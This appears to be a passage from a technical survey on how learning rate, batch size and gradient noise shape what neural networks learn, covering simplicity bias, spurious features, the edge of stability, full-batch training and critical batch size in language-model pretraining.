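In another experiment, the linear feature predicted the correct label for only 95% of examples, while each slab feature still did so for all of them. The networks again used only the linear feature and reached 94% to 95% test accuracy. They fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions. Shah and colleagues searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and chose the settings with the best validation accuracy. They note that some version of SGD might still avoid the problem.

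They also proved that a network with one hidden layer puts roughly √d times as much weight on a linear feature as on an equally predictive 3-slab feature. Earlier work had relied on specially constructed datasets, so Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) gave a general definition of the bias for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can harm groups of examples that are harder for the network to learn, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

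### How a large initial learning rate changes the order

*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) attributes the benefit of starting with a large learning rate and cutting it later to the order in which a network learns two kinds of pattern.

- The noisy pattern needs only a straight boundary, but a network must see many examples to find the right one. They call it "hard-to-generalize, easy-to-fit".
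- The repeated pattern needs a nonlinear boundary but hardly varies, so a few examples are enough. They call it "easy-to-generalize, hard-to-fit".

In their example, 20% of the data contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the repeated one, and 60% both.

| | Noisy pattern learned from | Repeated pattern learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Large learning rate, then a cut | 80% of the data | 20% |
| Small learning rate throughout | 20% | 80% |

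With a small learning rate, the network quickly memorizes the repeated pattern. It then labels every example containing that pattern confidently, so the gradient on those examples almost vanishes and the network learns little from the noisy pattern in them. With a large learning rate, the network first learns the noisy pattern, from every example that has it, and learns the repeated pattern only after the learning rate is cut. A linear classifier could fit the noisy pattern, but learning it takes more data.

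The repeated pattern lies along three directions, z − ζ, z and z + ζ, where ζ is very short. The middle direction has the label 1 and the outer two have the label −1. If g is the score from this part of the input, g(z) must be above both g(z − ζ) and g(z + ζ). A ReLU network can do this only if some units switch on or off between these directions. Large noisy steps keep changing which units are on, so the network cannot maintain such an arrangement. Li, Wei and Ma proved that g(z + ζ) + g(z − ζ) − 2g(z) then stays close to zero. This means the score at z is almost the average of the other two, so it cannot be clearly positive while both of them are clearly negative. After the learning rate is cut, few units switch on or off during training, and the network can learn the repeated pattern without losing the noisy one.

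The gain in accuracy comes from the test examples that contain only the noisy pattern. Suppose there are 100 training examples per input dimension and 0.5% of them contain only the noisy pattern. That is one such example for every two dimensions, which is too few to find the right boundary. The theorems then give a test error of order 0.005 for a small learning rate and 0.0005 for a large one that is later cut, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The proof uses artificial Gaussian noise, equally strong in all directions, instead of batch noise.

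They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by adding a small patch that identified the label. About 20% of the images had no patch, 16% had only a patch and 64% had both. A network with a small learning rate learned the patch almost immediately, while one with a large learning rate learned it only after that rate was cut. The small-rate network reached 70% accuracy on images without patches, compared with about 83% for a small-rate network trained on the ordinary dataset. Adding noise before each activation layer also delayed learning the patch, which supports noise as the explanation for the delay.

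### Conflicting examples and confident mistakes

The patch never contradicted the label. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues studied the more common problem of a spurious feature that is wrong for a few training examples. They trained networks until the networks classified every training example correctly, with at least three seeds per setting. In their test data, the spurious feature did not predict the label, so a network that used only color to classify images of the ten digits would score about 10%.

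The table gives the lowest and highest average test accuracy across the learning rates tested. The higher values generally came from the larger learning rates. The last column shows how compressible the networks were, measured as the share of test accuracy that remained after removing between 10% and 90% of the neurons or filters.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Feature to learn | Conflicting examples | Test accuracy | Accuracy kept after pruning |
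|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | parity of a short bit string | parity of a longer one | 10% | 55.3–85.7% | 56–78% |
| Moon-star | position | shape | 10% | 74.3–81.2% | 95–97% |
| Colored MNIST | color | digit | 2.5% | 68.3–91.5% | 25–77% |
| Double MNIST | right digit | left digit | 2.5% | 85.4–95.6% | 29–71% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | type of image damage | object | 10% | 35.2–47.8% | 27–80% |
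| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | photograph | 10% | 26.2–47.5% | 31–74% |

The parity and moon-star experiments used fully connected networks, and the others used ResNet18. The effect depended on the network. On Double MNIST, ResNet50's accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 95.7% across learning rates. On MNIST-CIFAR, a fully connected network trained with 25% conflicting examples stayed at about 35% accuracy regardless of the learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues left out learning rates at which training diverged or test accuracy collapsed, so the ranges do not show how much an excessive learning rate can reduce accuracy.

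They also fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on two more realistic datasets. Hair color correlates with gender in CelebA's portraits, and background correlates with bird type in Waterbirds. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%, and larger learning rates again did better. Results on Waterbirds were similar.

Small batches had almost the same effect on accuracy as large learning rates. Varying the batch size instead of the learning rate, apparently from 100 examples down to 3, gave ResNet18 accuracies between 68.4% and 90.3% on Colored MNIST. However, networks trained with small batches were less compressible than those trained with large learning rates, keeping at most 66% of their accuracy after pruning, compared with 80%.

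The proposed explanation starts early in training, when the network relies on the spurious feature. A large learning rate makes the network's scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its mistakes on conflicting examples, and cross-entropy loss is high for confident mistakes. For example, suppose there are two labels, a batch contains 5 conflicting examples and 95 ordinary ones, and on every example the score of the label suggested by the spurious feature exceeds the other label's score by k.

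| Lead k | Loss on a conflicting example | Loss on an ordinary example | Conflicting examples' share of the loss | Their share of the total pull on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 18% | 13% |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.049 | 77% | 51% |
| 5 | 5.01 | 0.0067 | 98% | 89% |

At a lead of 5, a twentieth of the batch provides most of the gradient, which pushes the network away from the spurious feature. With a small learning rate, this push is weaker, so the network can keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions.

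Barsbey and colleagues report that test accuracy correlated very strongly with the largest share of the loss that came from conflicting examples at any point in training. A correlation across learning rates cannot show which came first. They also prove that the gradient on the part of the network that uses the spurious feature eventually becomes much larger than the gradient on the rest. The proof assumes that the part using the right feature has already settled, so it does not explain how the network learned that feature.

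Their results also indicate that the sparse features Andriushchenko and colleagues found at large learning rates are probably a by-product of those rates and not the cause of the higher accuracy. Some learning rates were high enough to improve accuracy and compressibility but not to make the hidden units' activity sparser.

On ordinary CIFAR and ImageNet, networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on image backgrounds. This suggests that part of the usual benefit of large learning rates comes from avoiding naturally occurring shortcuts in the data.

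### Which examples gain at the edge of stability

Unusual examples also have a large influence in full-batch training. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks with squared loss and η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached the threshold of 200, they split the run in two. In one branch they kept the learning rate the same, and training stayed at the edge of stability. In the other they halved it, which raised the threshold to 400 and let the sharpness grow again. They compared the branches at equal values of η times the number of steps, to account for the second branch's shorter steps.

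They followed four groups of 50 images. Relative to the branch that left the edge, staying there had the following effects.

| Group | How they chose or made it | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | close to the average of their class | learned more slowly | no gain |
| Boundary | similar images have mixed labels | learned more slowly | no gain |
| Distant | typical images pushed far away from the other class | learned faster | no gain |
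| Mislabeled | typical images with the wrong label | learned faster | learned faster |

The theory starts from the extra push −(α/β)∇S that, in the self-stabilization argument of Damian and colleagues, keeps the sharpness S from rising. For a group with average loss $\ell_k$, this push lowers the loss at the rate

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\nabla \ell_k\cdot\nabla S.$$

A group gains if the changes that lower the sharpness also lower its loss, and loses if they raise it. Kwag and colleagues mostly tracked a simpler quantity that uses the top Hessian eigenvector u:

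$$(\nabla \ell_k\cdot u)^2 = \lVert\nabla \ell_k\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_k,$$

where θ_k is the angle between the group's gradient and u. It ignores whether the push helps or hurts, but when they calculated the exact term, both measures ranked the same group highest at 77% of the checkpoints.

A group therefore gains only if its gradient points along u and stays large. Soon after the run reached the edge, cos²θ was 0.68 for the distant images and 0.47 for the mislabeled ones, but 0.09 for the boundary images and 0.02 for the typical ones. One experiment tested the first condition by moving the distant images equally far in random directions instead of a shared one. Their gradients then partly canceled, the alignment collapsed, and most of the advantage disappeared.

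The second condition can fail under cross-entropy. Once the network classifies the distant images confidently, their gradients shrink, even though they still point along u. For example, if the gradient's length falls from 1 to 0.05, an influence of 0.68 drops to 0.0017. The network's predictions still disagree with the wrong labels, so the mislabeled images keep large gradients and become the only group to gain.

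The pattern also appeared with SGD, momentum and two convolutional networks, although mislabeled images gained most in the residual network. With five or ten ImageNet classes, every group did better after leaving the edge. For cats and dogs, boundary images were the farthest from their class averages and gained most. In a single-seed test, staying at the edge also made the network more resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes to boundary images. When Kwag and colleagues pushed the distant images farther out, those images gained most instead, and the improvement in robustness reversed.

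These experiments suggest that the mechanism Barsbey and colleagues propose has a drawback. Early in training, a correctly labeled digit in the wrong color and a mislabeled digit both contradict the rule the network is following, so both produce large gradients. These gradients can lead the network to learn a usable feature that the exceptions share, but if the exceptions are labeling errors, the network can only memorize them.

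### Which sense of simpler survives

Large learning rates do not consistently make networks rely on the simplest feature. They delayed learning of the nonlinear patch in the CIFAR-10 experiment but weakened reliance on color in Colored MNIST. In both experiments, the network ended up using a feature that applied to more of the data.

Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, link such sharing to stability. Their coherence measure σ describes how far the losses on different examples curve in the same directions. It is 1 if each example has its own direction and N if all N examples have the same one. SGD diverges from a minimum if

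$$\lambda_{\max} \ge \frac{\sigma}{\eta}\left(\frac{N}{B}-1\right)^{-1/2}.$$

This condition favors solutions that share features over those that memorize each example separately only if memorizing an example requires more curvature than fitting it with a shared feature. If the loss on each example has curvature h in both solutions, the sharpness λ_max is h/N for the memorizing solution and h for the shared one, and the condition is the same for both. At equal sharpness, the condition would rule out the memorizing solution first, but the sharpness is usually not equal.

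Description length can count exceptions as part of a function's complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to correct its predictions on the training data. For the 60,000 colored digits, correcting the color rule takes about 0.25 bits per image, or 15,000 bits in total, if the wrong colors are random. A shape rule that makes no mistakes therefore has a shorter total description if stating it takes fewer than 15,000 bits more than stating the color rule. With only 1,000 images, the corrections take 250 bits, so the color rule would probably have the shorter total description.

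In experiments on a modified Colored MNIST, networks moved from the color shortcut to the digit's shape as the training set grew, as this theory predicts. With still more data, they can switch to complicated cues that identify where an image came from, but these cues fail when the source changes. The theory treats a network as an ideal compressor and does not include the learning rate, so it cannot explain why a small learning rate leaves a network with the color rule and memorized exceptions.

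These results best fit a definition of simplicity as a short description of the whole training set, including its exceptions. The compressibility measurements by Barsbey and colleagues also support this definition, but they did not count decision regions, so their results don't show whether the networks that rely on shape also have simpler boundaries.

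## Where the effect of batch size disappears

Small batches gave simpler or more accurate networks in most of the experiments described so far. Nearly all of those experiments used training recipes that suit small batches and showed the network the same images many times. The advantage shrinks or disappears when researchers change either condition.

### Full-batch training that matches SGD

Hoffer and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy of large batches to fewer updates. They started from standard small-batch recipes, raised the batch size to 4,096, then added three corrections one at a time.

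| Training | ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small batches (128 or 256) | 92.83% | 73.70% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 86.10% | 68.15% |
| + larger learning rate | 89.30% | 69.05% |
| + normalization over groups of 128 | 90.50% | 71.20% |
| + as many updates as with small batches | 93.07% | 73.57% |

Batch normalization rescales each hidden unit by its average and spread within the batch, so a larger batch also changes what the network computes during training. Matching the number of updates took 32 times as many epochs for ResNet44 and 16 times as many for the Wide-ResNet.

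Hoffer and colleagues found that the weights' distance from their starting point grew only as the logarithm of the number of updates. If the weights must travel a distance d to reach a minimum of width d, the number of updates needed grows exponentially with d, so a short run ends in a narrower minimum.

However, the corrected runs had as much total noise as the small-batch runs, because their learning rate followed the square-root rule and they took the same number of steps. The experiment therefore shows that a large batch can match a small one, but it doesn't show that noise is unnecessary for training.

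In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed batch noise by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step. They computed batch normalization over fixed blocks of 128 images so that it added no randomness. With the settings that work for SGD, the full-batch network was about 20 percentage points less accurate than the SGD-trained one. They then changed the training recipe in stages.

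| Training | Epochs | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| + gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| + gradient penalty, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| + penalty on blocks of 32 instead of 128 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

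Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, here 0.25. It kept training stable when the loss spiked at the edge of stability. Longer training and clipping together closed about nine tenths of the gap and brought the training loss close to that of SGD. Most of the original gap therefore came from poor optimization, and only the last two points came from a difference in generalization.

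Geiping and colleagues closed that two-point gap by explicitly adding the hidden penalty of shuffled SGD to the loss. At the original learning rate, the penalty raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70%. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, to 93.75%. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD barely helped (95.81%), as expected if SGD already had most of the penalty's effect.

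The full-batch run has no randomness from batches, but part of its explicit penalty measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ. This part is about four times as large for blocks of 32 as for blocks of 128. The penalty thus reproduces one effect of batch randomness, which is to push these gradients closer together.

Random crops and mirror images are another source of randomness, so Geiping and colleagues also trained without them. The full-batch network reached 89.17% accuracy, compared with 84.32% for SGD with default settings and 90.07% for SGD with retuned settings. When they trained on ten fixed, altered copies of every image, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. The full-batch recipe also worked on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, where it slightly beat SGD. On VGG-16 it was half a percentage point behind, less than the variation between SGD runs.

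The gradient noise in ordinary SGD is therefore sufficient to reach this accuracy without an added penalty, but it is not necessary. Not every kind of noise is sufficient. Simple additive noise lowered the accuracy of the unmodified full-batch run from 75.42% to 61.41%, and simple multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%. These experiments measured accuracy and the shape of the loss surface, but nobody has counted the decision regions of the full-batch networks, so it is unknown whether their boundaries are as simple as those of networks trained with SGD.

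### Networks found by random search

If a network can generalize without noise, perhaps it can do so without gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with an algorithm called guess-and-check, which redraws every weight at random until the network labels all the training examples correctly. Any simplicity in the resulting networks must come from the architecture and the distribution of random weights.

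The method works only with tiny datasets. Random labels for n examples from two classes are all correct with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in 65,000 for 16 examples and one in four billion for 32. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, but its more than 10,000 parameters still make it large for so few images. They showed that it could label all the training images correctly while getting 10,000 test images wrong.

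Guess-and-check rarely found such bad solutions. At the same training loss, after correcting for the scale of the weights, its networks were about as accurate on test images as those trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that weights that fit the data and generalize well fill far more of the weight space than weights that fit it and generalize badly. If so, a training method would usually find a good solution simply because most solutions are good.

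Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that poor starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage in this comparison. Chiang and colleagues drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, which produces very large scores. Once a network with such large scores labels every example correctly, its loss and gradients are close to zero. For example, if the correct label's score leads by 20, the example's effect on the weights is only about two billionths of its full strength. SGD then almost stops while the boundary is still close to the training images.

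Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. SGD used batches of two images for 60 epochs.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard smaller starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights does not affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant does not change any predicted label. When Peleg and Hein continued training networks found by guess-and-check with SGD, almost all of them improved, even though they already fitted the training images perfectly.

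They then varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks were more accurate when trained with SGD, but width made little difference under guess-and-check. Deeper networks did worse under guess-and-check, and worse or the same under SGD. Peleg and Hein concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm of depth from the architecture, at least with so little data. Chiang and colleagues had found that width also helped guess-and-check, but they compared networks at equal loss after dividing the scores by the size of the weights, and the effect of this correction isn't comparable across widths. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the network's steepest measured response to its input, the trend reversed.

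Guess-and-check did far better than the 50% expected from guessing labels, so the architecture accounts for much of the accuracy. The remaining 13 points came from gradient descent as a whole. Peleg and Hein used the same batch size throughout, so their result does not show how much of that gain came from noise.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the success of guess-and-check to the way weights define a function, arguing that networks with random weights usually compute simple functions. The paper reproduced the result of Chiang and colleagues with squared loss instead of cross-entropy, but could not reproduce it with an architecture designed to have no bias toward simple functions.

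*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves an answer to its title question for one case, in which a product of weight matrices is used to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. For example, in a 2 by 2 matrix of rank one, each row is a multiple of the other, so if the first row is (1, 2) and the second begins with 3, the missing entry is 6.

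With two very wide weight matrices, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become nearly independent. The three known entries then give almost no information about the fourth, so guess-and-check fills it in at random. Alexander and colleagues proved that as width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. Gradient descent from small starting weights does well on this problem. With many layers, one direction dominates the random product, which makes it nearly rank one. A nearly rank-one matrix that fits the three known entries has a fourth entry close to 6. Alexander and colleagues also proved that guess-and-check becomes perfect as depth grows, for linear networks with suitably scaled random weights.

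Greater depth helps here but hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments, so the architecture's effect depends on the task as well as the network. There is also no direct way to run guess-and-check on a full dataset. Fan and colleagues measured the volumes of minima on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training reached larger minima than the alternatives they tested, which indirectly supports the volume hypothesis. On a spiral-shaped toy dataset and on modular arithmetic, training sometimes reached smaller minima than the alternatives. This does not refute the hypothesis, because many small minima can together fill more space than one large one.

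### Training on each example once

In the experiments above, the training set was fixed and many functions fitted it equally well. In single-pass training, each batch contains new examples, so its gradient is on average the gradient of the loss on new data. Suppose two functions agree on the first million examples but one is worse on the rest. If training uses only those million examples, the two losses are equal, and only an implicit bias can determine which function is learned. Once training moves on to new examples, the worse function soon has a higher loss, and the gradient favors the better one.

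The hidden penalty also changes. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on new data, and take two steps on independent batches. The weights reach

$$\theta - \eta g_1 - \eta\,(g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1) + O(\eta^3),$$

where the subscripts refer to the two batches. Because the batches are independent, the average of H₂g₁ is Hg, and the average position is θ − 2ηg + η²Hg. Full-batch gradient descent on the loss on new data would end at the same place, up to terms in η³. The extra penalty on disagreement between examples appears only when SGD is compared with gradient flow on the fixed training set.

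The loss surface of a neural network has many valleys, though, so noise could still lead training into a better one. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested this on images and text in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, comparing batch sizes after equal numbers of updates.

| Network | Single-pass data | Reused data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images | 50,000 of the images |
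| ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network | ImageNet, 10 epochs with altered images | 128,000 images |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | C4, a collection of web text | about 100 million tokens |

ImageNet is too small for a true single pass, so the ten epochs only approximate one.

When the data were reused, large batches often lowered the test loss faster at first, but their loss then leveled off and small batches ended lower. With fresh data, larger batches were better at every stage. The curves for reused and fresh data stayed close together for much of training and separated only when the reused data began to limit progress.

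Comparing runs after the same number of updates favors large batches, because they have used more data. With a fixed amount of data, small batches allow more updates, so they can reach a lower loss. Vyas and colleagues regard this as a computational advantage, not a preference for different functions.

Vyas and colleagues tested whether gradient noise leads a network to a different kind of solution by raising the batch size partway through training, which reduces the noise. When they switched GPT-2 small from batches of 64 to 512 after 2,880 updates, its loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted in time. This suggests that the noise had not led to a different kind of solution, because the network should then have stayed different after the noise fell. They call the path of training without noise the "golden path" and propose that SGD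 follows a noisy version of it.

They also measured the distance between two networks' predictions as half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities, averaged over test inputs. After the switch, the distance to a low-noise network with the same loss was almost the same as the distance between two low-noise networks that differed only in their random starting weights, so the noise had no measurable lasting effect on the function. However, an average over ordinary test inputs could miss differences on unusual ones.

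Their theorem covers only a quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise, which is a narrower setting than the experiments. There, the average path is the same at every noise level, and more noise raises the expected loss. A quadratic with a single minimum has only one solution, whether or not the data are reused, so the theorem cannot explain why fresh data matter.

Some forms of regularization can still help when the training data are fresh. Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay could lower the loss in single-pass training, possibly because it helps the network optimize.

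### The critical batch size

Researchers usually choose a language model's batch size for efficiency. The critical batch size is the largest batch that gives about the same loss as smaller ones after training on the same number of tokens, provided the learning rate is adjusted. Above it, each extra example in the batch reduces the loss by less.

A common estimate, from McCandlish and colleagues in 2018, is

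$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,C}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}.$$

The noise variance of a batch gradient is tr C/B, where C is the covariance of the per-example gradients and B is the batch size. It equals the squared gradient norm when B is tr C divided by that squared norm. If tr C is 1,000 and the squared norm is 1, this happens at 1,000 examples. At 100 examples, the noise variance is ten times the squared norm and a larger batch helps a lot, while at 10,000 it is a tenth of the squared norm and increasing the batch further gains little.

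Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, point out that this formula assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in all directions, while language models train with Adam on very uneven loss surfaces. They measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, open language models with one billion and seven billion parameters. They started several runs with larger batches from a saved checkpoint, raised the learning rate by the square-root rule, and trained each run on two billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes.

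The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or almost 17 million tokens. The two models gave similar curves. The noise formula underestimated the measured values by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model while doubling the batch size at two points as the critical size grew. This run needed 43% fewer updates than the original and ended with a slightly lower loss. Less noise for most of the run therefore did no harm here, which agrees with Vyas and colleagues.

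### The edge of stability in language models

When a model trains on fresh data, there is no fixed training set that many different functions could fit, but the learning rate can still limit the curvature of the loss. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* looked for this limit at over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pre-training runs. The models had 43 million to 787 million parameters and were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

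Sharpness alone is not enough to find the limit in such runs. Because Adam rescales the gradients, the curvature must be rescaled in the same way. For example, a direction with curvature 100 and a typical gradient size of 10 has an effective curvature of 10. Curvature also varies between batches, as with plain SGD. In some directions, the loss surface curves slightly downward. On a quadratic with curvature −1, each step multiplies the distance from the center by 1 + η, so gradient descent diverges at every learning rate.

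The authors therefore tested stability by simulation. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with quadratic approximations for a series of batches and added just enough upward curvature to cancel any downward curvature. They then simulated training on these quadratics at several learning rates. The critical learning rate was the lowest rate at which the weights moved beyond a set distance. A run is at the edge of stability if its learning rate is close to this value.

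| Stage or setting | Critical learning rate compared with the actual one |
|---|---|
| Much of training before the learning rate decays | about equal |
| After a large cut in the learning rate | well above it for the rest of the run |
| Batches below a threshold size | above every rate tested, after early training |
| Very high peak learning rate (0.04) | about a tenth of it |

After a smaller cut, the critical rate sometimes fell back to the actual rate, so training returned to the edge. At the very high peak rate, the simulated training diverged while the real training continued, but its final loss was worse.

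The effect of batch size was different in the small image experiments, where batch sharpness reached the stability limit at every batch size. Part of the difference may come from the scaling rule, which gave smaller batches a smaller learning rate. Across five text datasets, the edge of stability appeared at a larger batch size when the critical batch size was larger. The paper defines the critical batch size as the largest one with a final loss within 0.3% of the best.

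Neither threshold is evidence of how simple the learned function is. The critical batch size describes how efficiently training uses its data. The edge of stability describes whether gradient descent with a slightly larger step would diverge on the quadratic approximation of the loss, and this can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. The theorems that use a limit on curvature to limit how complicated the function can be apply to networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss on a fixed training set. Pre-training a language model meets none of these conditions, and the experiments did not measure how sensitive or complicated the models' functions were.

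The signs of the edge of stability also depend on the optimizer. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Muon without momentum in language models of 22 million to one billion parameters. Muon keeps the directions of a weight matrix's gradient but makes them equally strong, so strengths of 5 and 0.1 in two directions both become 1.

When gradient descent bounces between two points in a valley of curvature 2/η, the loss stays level and each step exactly reverses the one before. With Muon, these two signs separate. The average loss stays level when the curvature along the step, suitably normalized, equals

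$$\frac{2\rho}{\eta},$$

where ρ is the share of the expected decrease in loss that survives the batch noise. It is 1 for the full batch. At η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.25, the threshold is 5 instead of 20. In the model with 130 million parameters, training reached this threshold before a broader measure of sharpness approached 2/η.

In the runs with 130 million and one billion parameters, successive steps were far from opposite in direction, although larger batches brought them closer to reversing each other. Random steps in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so Chen and colleagues also checked a small Transformer. There, steps from different batches at the same weights pointed slightly the same way on average, but successive steps during training pointed in slightly opposite directions. The tendency to turn back therefore came from the movement of the weights, not the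 randomness of the batches.

They also raised the learning rate at saved checkpoints of the two smaller models. In some cases, the loss rose at first, but the validation loss was lower at the end of training.
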